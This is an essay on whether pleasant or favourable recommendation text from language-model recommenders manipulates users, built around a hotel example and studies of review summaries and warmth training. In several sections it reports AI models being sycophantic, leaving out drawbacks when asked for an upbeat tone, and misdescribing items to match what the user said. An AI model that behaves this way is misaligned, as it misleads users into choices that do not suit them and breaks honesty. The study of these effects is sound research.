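# Can pleasant-tone recommendation text manipulate users into accepting recommendations?

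## What is the worry about pleasant-sounding recommendations?

A recommender system is software that suggests a few items to a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service, the hotels on a booking site or the products in an online shop. Most such systems have relied on collaborative filtering. They record what each user clicked, bought or rated, look for patterns (people who liked two particular films tended to like a third), and use those patterns to predict how much each user will like each item. The items with the highest predictions go to the top of the list. This method needs no text, because it represents a film as an identification number with a history of ratings.

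Many services show text beside a recommendation to say why the item may suit the user, and researchers call that text an explanation. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" roughly describes how the shop's software found the item. But Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, also accept "It is a funny comedy" as an explanation, even where the software used only other people's ratings. Some researchers reserve "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism and use "justification" for a plausible reason to like the item, a distinction that Balog and Radlinski (2020) set out in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*. Here, "explanation" has the wider sense and covers any such text, whether or not it describes the mechanism.

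Programmers long produced these lines from templates, with a gap for the name of an actor or a director. With language models, they no longer need a template. *A Review of Modern Recommender Systems Using Generative Models (Gen-RecSys)* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which researchers train models to explain recommendations on sentences from customer reviews, because reviewers often say why they chose a thing. Larger models can write an explanation from an instruction and a few facts, and can hold a conversation in which the user asks for something, gets a suggestion and objects to it. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is a commercial example. Recommenders that use language models in this way are called generative recommenders, and what they write is nearly always justification. Said (2024) observes in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* that the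 text gives reasons why the item makes sense for the user but doesn't explain how the algorithm works.

Recommendations written as free text can vary in tone, unlike a list of hotels sorted by predicted rating. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares older recommender systems with generative ones point by point. It lists "tone and style" as "not relevant or minimal" for the older systems and "highly relevant" for the generative ones.

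### What counts as accepting a recommendation

Studies in this field report that some text raised "acceptance", but the word covers acts that differ greatly in how serious they are. A click is the least serious, followed by a stated intention. Balog and Radlinski, for example, asked people who had not seen a film "Would you watch it?" and recorded their answers on a five-point scale. Actually choosing among several items is more serious, as is buying or booking something with one's own money. An effect on clicks or stated intentions need not carry over to choices or purchases. Someone who clicks on a hotel because of its breakfast may read the guest reviews a minute later and leave.

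Some experiments use a language model in place of a human user. In *Beyond Persuasion*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a film-goer and rate the film-goer's intention to watch a film from 1 to 5 after seeing the title, again after reading the recommender's explanation, and a third time after seeing the full information about the film. The procedure is inexpensive, and the researchers also ran a human evaluation to check the automatic scores. However, it measures a simulated person's stated intention, not actual purchases.

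### Seven goals, two of which can conflict

The field has settled on Tintarev and Masthoff's list of seven purposes that an explanation can serve. A fictional hotel will help to tell them apart. It serves a good breakfast, is on a noisy street and has an average guest rating of 3.4 out of 5 stars.

| Goal | What the explanation should do | A line about the hotel that would serve it |
|---|---|---|
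| Transparency | Show how the system works | "You booked two hotels with breakfast last year, so we looked for a third." |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "We assume you want to be in the centre. Change this." |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | "We earn the same commission on every hotel in this list." |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well | "Good breakfast, but a poor choice for light sleepers." |
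| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy | "Book tonight and wake up to a good breakfast!" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Breakfast good, street noisy, 3.4 stars." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Any of the above, in prose that is a pleasure to read |

The goals can conflict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), an interdisciplinary synthesis, gives the example of an explanation that makes a system more transparent but less trusted, because it reveals something users dislike. The conflict that matters here is between persuasiveness and effectiveness. Suppose two people read about the hotel, one who sleeps through anything and one who wakes when a car passes. A persuasive text gets both of them to book, while an effective text gets the heavy sleeper to book and sends the light sleeper elsewhere. The goals conflict only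 for the light sleeper, for whom a more persuasive text is a less effective one. How often they conflict in practice therefore depends on how well the software chose the item. If it suggested only hotels that suited the reader, persuading people to book them would do no harm.

Oversold items also seem to annoy people more than undersold ones. In earlier work that Tintarev and Masthoff summarise, users judged an explanation less helpful when it led them to expect too much than when it led them to expect too little, and overestimation was more harmful for expensive purchases such as holidays and cameras. In their own four experiments, each with 33 to 48 participants, Tintarev and Masthoff expected explanations tailored to the reader's tastes to help people judge films and cameras better. Tailoring instead made the explanations less effective, though it may have improved satisfaction.

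A reader has little chance of noticing the difference at the time. Balog and Radlinski asked crowd workers to read a stranger's account of their tastes, recommend a film and write an explanation aimed at one of the seven goals. The strangers then rated each explanation on all seven. "Makes me want to watch this movie" stood for persuasiveness, and "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie" for effectiveness. These are separate questions, yet the answers rose and fell together, and trust went up and down with them. What pulls the two goals apart is the evening at the cinema or the night in the hotel, and the rating came before that. (Trying to persuade did not obviously work, either. In the version of the survey that showed one film at a time, texts written to persuade scored 2.86 out of 4 for persuasiveness, against 3.12 for neutral synopses from a search engine and 3.27 for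 texts written to help the reader decide. With about thirty ratings in each group, these gaps may be chance.)

A company has reasons to care more about getting users to accept a recommendation than about whether it serves them. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, defines persuasiveness as raising the probability that users interact with an item. It adds that this mainly benefits sellers and content creators and has no bearing on whether the explanation honestly reflects the model. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that providers may build systems that weigh their own prices and profits against the customer's interest. Clicks and sales also appear in a company's records the same day, while harm to the user, such as a bad night's sleep, may never appear there.

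### The worry as an argument

Put as an argument, the worry has four premises.

1. Generative recommenders describe items more favourably than the facts warrant.
2. Favourable text raises acceptance.
3. It does so by a route that does not track whether the item suits the user.
4. Influence of that kind is manipulation.

The conclusion that generative recommenders manipulate users into accepting recommendations follows only if the same text satisfies all of the first three premises. If nobody acts on the texts that exaggerate, or if the texts that lead users to accept recommendations are accurate, the argument fails even though each premise is true of some texts.

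Researchers can determine whether systems overstate how good items are without asking users. They can take items with known merits and defects, have a system describe them, and count the defects it omits and the merits it invents. If its descriptions of poor hotels were as unflattering as the guest reviews, that would cast doubt on the premise that systems overstate.

The claim that pleasant wording makes users more likely to accept a recommendation should be tested with an experiment that randomly assigns users to read different descriptions of the same item. More bookings among readers of the favourable version would support the claim, while equal or fewer bookings would count against it. Bookings could well fall if readers recognise a sales pitch and are put off by it. Bookings should carry more weight here than questionnaire answers.

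A difference in bookings is not enough to establish the third premise, because favourable text might work by drawing attention to merits that the reader will enjoy. One would also have to know who made the extra bookings. If they came mostly from people who then liked the hotel, the text was useful to them. If light sleepers booked as readily as heavy sleepers and regretted it in the morning, the premise holds. This evidence is the hardest to collect, since somebody has to follow users after they accept the recommendation.

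No experiment can establish the fourth premise by itself, because the premise defines manipulation. We can test it by looking for influence that fits the definition but that nobody would call manipulative, such as the smell of a bakery or a waiter's good mood, and asking whether some further ingredient, such as a false impression or an intention to exploit, is what makes influence manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what that ingredient is.

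### One hotel, four descriptions

"Pleasant-sounding" and "favourable" are easy to run together, and the argument above speaks only of favourable text. Here is the hotel in four versions.

| Version | Text | Tone | Facts given | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The hotel serves a good breakfast. The street is noisy. Guests rate the hotel 3.4 out of 5." | Neutral | All | Yes |
| B | "How lovely that you are planning a trip! A good breakfast awaits you. The street is noisy, and guests rate the hotel 3.4 out of 5." | Warm | All | Yes |
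| C | "How lovely that you are planning a trip! A good breakfast awaits you. Guests rate the hotel 3.4 out of 5." | Warm | Noise left out | Yes |
| D | "How lovely that you are planning a trip! A good breakfast awaits you. The street is quiet, and guests rate the hotel 3.4 out of 5." | Warm | Noise replaced by quiet | No |

B differs from A only in tone. C adds selective emphasis, which means choosing true facts that make an item look better than the full set would. D adds a falsehood. If an experiment compares only A with D and finds more bookings for D, it can't show whether the tone, the selective emphasis or the falsehood caused the increase. The same question applies to any comparison of a "neutral" text with a "promotional" one.

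The argument applies quite differently to the four versions. A reader who wants a quiet room and books after reading D has reasoned well from a false statement, and we hardly need a theory of manipulation to object to that. The greeting doesn't matter here, because "The street is quiet" would mislead just as well in the flat tone of A. Every sentence in C is true, but a reader who assumes that a serious drawback would have been mentioned will expect a better hotel than the real one.

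Version B, which withholds nothing, is the hard case and the one the title question is about. It can satisfy the first premise only if readers take its warmth as a sign of quality, as they might take a friend's enthusiasm. If a system describes every hotel with the same warmth, whether guests give it 3.4 stars or 4.8, the warmth carries no information, and a reader who treats it as information is mistaken even though the text says nothing false. B is also hard to write. Changing "a good breakfast" to "a wonderful breakfast" makes a bigger claim, so the comparison with A no longer isolates tone.

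### What researchers on generative recommenders fear

Most of the concern in the technical literature is about C and D. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists both. Language models may produce explanations that are inaccurate yet persuasive (D). A model that engineers have tuned heavily to individual tastes may also mention only an item's good sides, because users like reading about those, and so give a slanted picture without any errors (C). Warnings about tone itself are rarer. *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2024), a user study of descriptions rewritten in six tones, ends by warning that tone may lead users to overestimate items.

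Qin and colleagues give an example of D in conversation, in which a recommender passes off *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy to a user who does not know the film. They argue that the models cater to what the user has just said instead of describing the item faithfully. If that holds for hotels too, guests who ask for a quiet street are the most likely to be told that the street is quiet, and they also have the most to lose if that is false.

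One version can turn into another without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), all at the image-sharing company Pinterest, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a photograph of litter that included used syringes and asked for a caption. Without further instructions, the model mentioned the syringes. When told to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible, it left them out and wrote an appeal for clean and green communities. The instruction was for something like B, but the result was something like C. Herlihy and colleagues call this "sanitization" and point out that automatic checks may well miss it, because nothing looks wrong if only the caption is checked. The example is a demonstration with an older model and gives no error rate, but it is easy to imagine a similar omission in a hotel description.

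Ranking alone steers people, since the hotel at the top of the list gets the attention. In the book *Recommendation with Generative Models*, Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why generation should make this worse. First, a generative system is not limited to existing descriptions, as a ranking system is, and can write a new one aimed at each user's interests and weaknesses. Second, it can draw on large amounts of personal data to do so, and shift what it offers in steps too small for the user to notice. Third, in a dialogue it can build rapport and answer objections, which makes its suggestions harder to refuse. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues go further and class persuasion, along with invented items, among the entirely new risks of generative recommenders. Such systems may get users to choose things they would otherwise ignore, "intentionally or not", and might quietly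 favour products with high margins. "Entirely new" seems too strong, since the book traces worries about persuasive and manipulative recommenders back to well before language models, although persuasion through generated prose is new.

These are reasons to expect an effect, but the book reports no measurement of one. Its illustrations (news feeds slanted towards a candidate, fake profiles that befriend people on social media) are very different from text about the breakfast at a 3.4-star hotel. Dialogue can also help guests, because they can ask an assistant whether the street is noisy, which they can't do with a ranked list, although the assistant may not answer honestly.

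In discussing how hard recommenders are to audit, the same book raises another worry, which may be the most troubling. When every user sees something different, users have no common text to compare, so any one of them would find it difficult to spot a harmful pattern. If a hotel on a noisy street printed "quiet street" in its brochure, one guest would complain and others who had read the same brochure would agree. If software writes "quiet" only to the guests who asked for quiet, each of them is disappointed privately, and the other guests, who never read the word, wouldn't understand the complaint.

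## Do recommender systems write more favourably than the facts warrant?

Some recommender systems write more favourably than the facts warrant because their designers trained them on praise. It is much less clear whether generative recommenders generally overstate the merits of what they suggest. The most striking field result is a wide gap in sentiment between hotel reviews and a language model's summaries of them, but the scoring method could have produced much of that gap even if every summary had been faithful.

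Researchers can judge whether a description is too favourable only if they know what the item is really like. Customer reviews are an imperfect but plentiful guide, so most of the measurements concern review summaries, the short paragraphs that a language model writes from customer reviews and that sites such as Amazon and TripAdvisor display beside the item. A review summary is the same for every visitor and may describe an item that no software recommended. But people read these summaries when they decide whether to accept an item, and researchers can check them against the reviews, which they can't easily do for a private conversation between a user and an assistant.

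### How a slant can arise

Designers sometimes make recommender systems write favourably on purpose. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empathetic Conversational Recommender Systems*, built a film recommender that picks up emotions in what the user writes and expresses emotion in its replies. The part that chooses the films serves the user rather well. If someone reacts badly to a mention of Shakespeare, it takes that into account, where a conventional system might suggest *Romeo and Juliet*. A separate part writes the replies. To teach it to sound enthusiastic, the researchers collected IMDb reviews and kept only those that gave the film 10 out of 10, reasoning that positive emotions make a conversation more persuasive and engaging. They also supplied facts about each film from a database so that the model would invent less.

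Even a poor film has a few admirers who gave it 10 out of 10. A model trained only on what they wrote learns to describe every film as its keenest fans do. The database doesn't correct this, since a poor film can have an accurate cast list. Zhang and colleagues judged the replies on emotional intensity, emotional persuasiveness, logical persuasiveness, informativeness and lifelikeness, but not on whether they matched the quality of the film.

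Recommendation text can also become too favourable without anyone intending it. Companies often finish training a language model by having people compare its answers, fitting a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and adjusting the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when it makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to affirm what the user believes even if the user is wrong. This happens when agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, because training moves the model towards those answers. The same mechanism could favour flattering hotel descriptions if the people comparing them prefer the cheerful ones and have never stayed at the hotel. This is a conjecture, because the paper analyses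 agreement with users, not praise for products.

Sellers and platforms have a commercial motive to write favourably. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires* (2026), Choi, Ghose and colleagues contrast an online shop whose review summaries give good and bad points with one whose summaries give only good points. In *Deception at Scale* (2025), Shen, Zhang and colleagues had language models write code for parts of online shops, and found that prompts stressing business interests led to significantly more deceptive designs. They studied buttons and banners, not descriptions, but a shop can give the same instruction to a model that writes descriptions.

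The reviews may also be slanted before a model summarises them. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, an economic study of Amazon, tracks products whose sellers buy fake reviews. A faithful summary of those reviews would still be too favourable and mislead shoppers about the product. A summary that is more favourable than its reviews can also be fair to the product if the reviewers were too harsh.

### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

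Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI-written summaries of 905 hotels in 21 large US cities with reviews of the same hotels. They collected the summaries in November 2025, along with 96,630 reviews from the preceding twelve months, about 107 per hotel. They used a program called VADER to score the sentiment of each text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), then subtracted each hotel's average review score from its summary's score.

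The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23, or 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a field study. The result held across cities and price tiers, and when Quan and Shen used only the latest six months of reviews. The gap was wider for hotels with lower ratings and for hotels with fewer reviews. Rating, number of reviews, price tier and city together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation. The predicted gap peaked at around 2.5 to 3 stars and fell towards zero as the rating approached 5. For low-quality hotels it reached as much as 0.45. The hotel on the noisy street, with 3.4 stars, would be near the peak.

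Quan and Shen suggest that training language models to be helpful and inoffensive may leave them with a lean towards positive wording, and that a model may fall back on this lean when it has few reviews to summarise. If so, summaries are least accurate for hotels with few reviews, where readers most need accuracy, and poor hotels can compete better with good ones. Quan and Shen call this "soft deception" and argue that it may meet the US legal standard for deceptive practices. Holtz, who discussed the study at a conference of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, described the finding more cautiously, saying that summarising reviews with a language model can be a "non-neutral transformation" of them. The study's figures support Holtz's description better than the claim of deception.

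### What the sentiment score measures

VADER works from a list of about 7,500 words and symbols. Ten people rated each of them from −4 to +4, and the list records the average. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, "good" has a score of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the scores of all the listed words in a text, with adjustments for negations, for words such as "very" and "but", and for exclamation marks. It then squeezes the total, x, into the range between −1 and +1. The formula appears in the program itself, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues publish as *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

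score = x / √(x² + 15)

If "great" is the only listed word in a text, x is 3.1 and the score is 3.1/√24.61, or about 0.62. If "great" occurs three times, x is 9.3 and the score is 0.92, although the longer text only repeats the same opinion of the hotel. Repetition also raises the score of a text that includes complaints. Three uses of "good" and one of "horrible" add up to 3.2, which gives 0.64. Nine uses of "good" and three of "horrible" give 0.93, although a quarter of the listed words are still negative. Two uses of "good" score 0.70 and six score 0.95, a difference close to that between the average review and the average summary in the hotel study.

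How much this matters depends on how many words of praise a summary contains compared with a typical review, which Quan and Shen do not report. Summaries probably contain more, because a guest may spend half a review on the taxi from the airport, while a summary consists almost entirely of opinions of the location, the staff and the rooms. VADER's *About the Scoring* recommends the score as a measure "for a given sentence", and its *Features and Updates* has an example of splitting longer texts into sentences.

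Averaging adds a second distortion. The program squeezes each review's score before Quan and Shen take the average, whereas a summary combines many reviews before the program squeezes its score. In a hypothetical set of hotels, the words of every favourable review add up to 9.3 and those of every unfavourable one to −9.3. A faithful summary mixes praise and complaint in the same proportion as the reviews, so that its total equals the average of theirs.

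| Favourable reviews | Average score of the reviews | Score of the faithful summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

This summariser doesn't soften anything, yet the gap has the shape that Quan and Shen found, peaking among mediocre hotels and falling to zero among the best. The pattern can therefore appear without any bias in the summaries. Real reviews are less tidy, so the table can't show how much of the measured gap is an artefact.

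The scale's maximum score of 1 has an effect in the same direction. If summaries score about 0.94 whatever the hotel, a hotel whose reviews average 0.85 has a gap of 0.09, and one whose reviews average 0.50 has a gap of 0.44. The worse hotel has the larger gap because its reviews score further below the maximum. Quan and Shen take the uniformly high scores as a sign that summaries make hotels look alike. That may be true, but any texts with enough positive words will have similar scores near the top of this scale.

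TripAdvisor's summaries may still soften complaints. Researchers could test this by listing the complaints made by, say, at least a tenth of a hotel's guests, then checking whether the summary mentions them and how strongly. They could also ask people to guess a hotel's star rating from the summary alone. If readers guessed an average of 4.2 stars for the noisy hotel, but its guests gave it 3.4, the summary would be too favourable, whatever its wording. A second group should guess from a random handful of the reviews, because people may be bad at turning any prose into stars.

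### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

In a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) mainly studied whose opinions reach the summary. They collected 16,851 products by entering 159 popular search terms on Amazon, and used a measure close to the guessing test, with a language model as the guesser.

Amazon's software picks out the themes that reviews mention most often. It then classifies the comments in only the reviews that mention those themes as positive or negative, and uses a small language model to turn the result into a paragraph. A review that mentions several common themes therefore counts for more, and one that describes an unusual defect may not count at all.

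Fake reviews do well under this procedure. Sellers typically refund the purchase price to their writers, who tend to praise the obvious features at some length because they have little else to report. Zhai and Ching examined reviews that earlier researchers had traced to known fake reviewers and to sellers who buy reviews. The fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 of the product's displayed themes each, compared with 0.21 themes for authentic reviews and 0.26 for authentic five-star reviews.

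To test whether this made the summaries more favourable, Zhai and Ching had GPT-4.1 predict the quality, on the star-rating scale, that a shopper would infer from each one. They compared products on the same page of search results and allowed for differences in average rating. Predicted quality was about 0.11 stars higher for products whose reviews were rated suspicious by a commercial site that grades review credibility. It was about 0.08 stars lower for goods sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, than for other sellers' goods. This second difference disappeared among products costing more than $100, for which refunding fake reviewers is expensive, so fake reviews are a plausible cause. The summaries have a small slant, which comes from selection, as in version C of the hotel description, rather than from a warm tone.

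Zhai and Ching do not use the same regressions to test whether summaries flatter products in general, but the coefficients imply that the average summary read as if the product had about 4.2 stars, while the average product had 4.4. For each star a product's rating dropped, its summary read about 1.2 stars worse. On this measure, Amazon's summaries were a little less favourable than the ratings and widened the differences between products. This doesn't prove that the summaries are fair, because GPT-4.1 may have scored them too harshly and the ratings may be too generous. Still, it is the opposite of what Quan and Shen report for hotels. Their finding is supported by a University of California San Diego study, described in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, in which language models changed the sentiment of what they summarised in about 26 per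 cent of cases and tended to lean positive.

Zhai and Ching also compared products' sales ranks before and after Amazon introduced the summaries on 14 August 2023, using data from 2022 to 2024. The ranks of products with suspicious reviews improved by about 20 per cent relative to similar products, which is like moving from 10,000th to 8,000th place. The ranks of goods sold by Amazon worsened by about 10 per cent relative to other sellers' goods. Neither difference had been developing before Amazon introduced the summaries.

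The timing suggests that the summaries helped these sellers, but the study has no comparison group of similar products without summaries. Anything else that began to help such sellers in late 2023 would look the same in the data. Zhai and Ching also sorted the products by credibility grades from about two years later, and some sellers may have started or stopped buying reviews in between. A difference in tone of a tenth of a star also seems small for a change in rank of a fifth, so if the summaries did help these sellers, part of the help may have come from putting generic praise at the top of the page.

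### Models trained to be warm

The reviews behind a summary can be slanted, and so can the choice of what to repeat. Asking a model for warmth might also make it less accurate, which would turn the harmless version B of the hotel description into version D, which describes the street as quiet. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested this outside shopping.

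They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five language models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warmer models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

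The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.6 on medicine and 7.43 on average. The original models' error rates had been between 4 and 35 per cent. When the user added a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the difference was 11.9 points. These averages are lower than the "+10 to +30 percentage points" in the paper's abstract, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) restated the upper figure as "up to 30% less accurate" in their press release.

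A guest who writes "I think this hotel is quiet" about a noisy hotel is mistaken in much the same way as someone who thinks London is the capital of France. If the result carries over to hotel recommendations, a warm assistant would be more likely to agree, and the guest would book because of an error the assistant should have corrected.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better; their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

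*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) disputed the explanation. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on the original replies as well as on warm ones. Training on the original replies did comparable or greater damage. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama fell from 74 to 65 per cent correct with either kind of training. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true, Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.34 with the original replies and to 0.42 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the declines come mainly from the mismatch between chatty training conversations and the tests.

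That objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Shi and colleagues retrained only models of about 8 billion parameters, on roughly ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, and small models are probably easier to damage. The cold training that left accuracy intact used much larger models. Shi and colleagues also found evidence against warmth in a further experiment, where they trained the models on answers to one set of questions, written either in a uniformly warm tone or in a tone suited to the subject. Training on the uniformly warm answers lowered all three models' scores on the honesty test, and each model scored higher when trained on the suited tone instead. A mismatch with the tests can't explain that difference, because both sets of answers were to the same questions.

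Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, without any retraining, lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73 to 62 per cent. The same instruction improved Llama's arithmetic but halved its score in medical reasoning, so the effect of warmth varies by model and task. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

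How the designer words the request appears to matter a good deal. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored higher on trivia than with any other prompt they tested. A hotel assistant given a similar instruction might well write version B, with both the greeting and the noisy street, though neither team asked its models to describe anything for sale.

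## How could a pleasant tone change a decision?

Version B of the hotel description gives the same facts as version A but adds a warm greeting. The greeting contains no information about the hotel, so if it increases bookings, it must do so by changing how guests feel, how carefully they read, or what they think of whoever is addressing them. Psychologists studied such effects decades before recommender systems generated text, in experiments involving razors, ground beef and the weather. These experiments suggest how a pleasant tone could sway a decision and why it might put people off.

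### A good mood mistaken for a good hotel

People often judge a thing by how they feel about it, but they may not know what caused the feeling. According to *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003), someone already in a good mood can mistake it for a response to the thing they are judging, and so judge that thing more favourably. A guest who smiles at "How lovely that you are planning a trip!" and then considers the hotel may mistake the good feeling for a reaction to the hotel and think better of it.

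Schwarz and Clore tested the idea twenty years earlier, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, with 61 students in one experiment and 84 people in another. The students sat in a small soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general. The experimenters had told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Recalling a sad event had little effect on the ratings of students who could blame the room for how they felt.

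In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students either on the first sunny days of spring or during a spell of rain. Students called on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those called on rainy days, unless the interviewer had begun by asking about the weather. The question drew the students' attention to a likely cause of their mood, and they stopped treating the mood as information about their lives.

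For recommendations, this predicts that a warm greeting works best on readers who don't notice its effect. A guest who thinks "the chatbot is just being cheerful" should discount the feeling. The evidence for this discounting is weaker than it looks, though, because in both experiments pointing to a cause made a difference only to people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore had expected this, since people look for an explanation of a bad mood more than of a good one. A guest cheered up by a greeting may therefore not look for the cause, and so may not discount the feeling.

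The size of the weather effect is also in doubt. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) points out that the reported effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million showed essentially no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Simonsohn does not think this refutes the theory about moods, and notes that weather has only a tiny effect on mood. But one friendly sentence is unlikely to improve a person's mood more than a change in the weather does, so any effect of pleasant tone through mood is probably small.

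A pleasant feeling can even count against an item. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which people who had been in a pleasant room were happier with their lives but less happy with their own housing, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. A delightful description of the hotel might likewise make its photographs look drab.

Prose can also feel pleasant simply because it is easy to read, and Schwarz and Clore (2007) report that people can base judgments on that feeling too. Language models write smoothly, so even the neutral version A might benefit a little. A fair test of tone therefore needs texts that are equally easy to read.

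### How praise for the breakfast could quieten the street

Besides moods, which can come from anywhere, people have feelings about the item itself. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines "affect" as the sense of goodness or badness that a thing evokes, which arises quickly and sometimes without awareness. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people rely on this overall impression instead of weighing the pros and cons. If people base their estimates of both risk and benefit on the same impression, anything that makes them like a thing should make it seem both more useful and less dangerous.

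Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, had 213 students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each text dealt only with risks or only with benefits. One said that nuclear power had a good safety record and federal inspectors. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risks from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

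In the 331 cases where a text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in only 45 per cent, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

These texts differed in their facts, not their tone, so the result is more relevant to version C of the hotel description, which leaves out the noise, than to version B, which mentions it. A guest who reads about a good breakfast and nothing about the street may form a good impression and assume that the street is fine. A warm tone might make that assumption even more optimistic, but Finucane and colleagues didn't test this.

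People may rely more on this shortcut when they are rushed. In a separate experiment with 54 students, Finucane and colleagues gave some of them about five seconds for each rating. These students' ratings of risk and benefit were more negatively correlated (−0.45 on average, against −0.33 without a time limit), though the difference was only borderline significant. Someone choosing a hotel on a phone while boarding a train is under similar time pressure.

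Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment on the three technologies with 1,552 people and found the same pattern, except that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. They also caution that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Readers may instead be reasoning from what they read. For example, a guest who reads that a hotel takes trouble over breakfast might reasonably guess that its management also takes trouble over the windows.

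### Careful readers and careless ones

Whether someone relies on such shortcuts depends partly on how much the decision matters to them. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route, they go by simple cues, such as whether they like the speaker. The more a decision affects them, the more likely they are to take the central route. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the model on students' opinions about an issue, and a later experiment applied it to a product.

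In that experiment, published in 1983 as *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed 160 students a booklet of magazine advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards and believed that Edge would soon be on sale in their town. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and believed that Edge would be on sale only far away. Some versions of the Edge advertisement gave strong arguments (the blade gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor) and others gave weak ones (the razor came in various colours). Some versions showed two famous athletes and others showed two ordinary-looking people. The students then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

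| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Not choosing a razor, ordinary people | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Not choosing a razor, famous athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| Choosing a razor, ordinary people | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| Choosing a razor, famous athletes | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Among students who weren't going to choose a razor, the athletes raised the average rating by about 1.1 points, and weak arguments with athletes got ratings at least as high as strong arguments without them. Strong arguments raised the rating by about 3.1 points among students who were going to choose one, and the athletes made no significant difference to their ratings.

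If readers respond to a warm tone as they do to a famous face, it should matter more for tonight's film than for a hotel, and more for a hotel than for a camera that costs a month's wages. Readers with something at stake may also judge a cheerful text with little substance harshly. Given weak arguments for a razor, students who expected to choose a razor rated it well below zero, and lower than students with no stake in the choice did.

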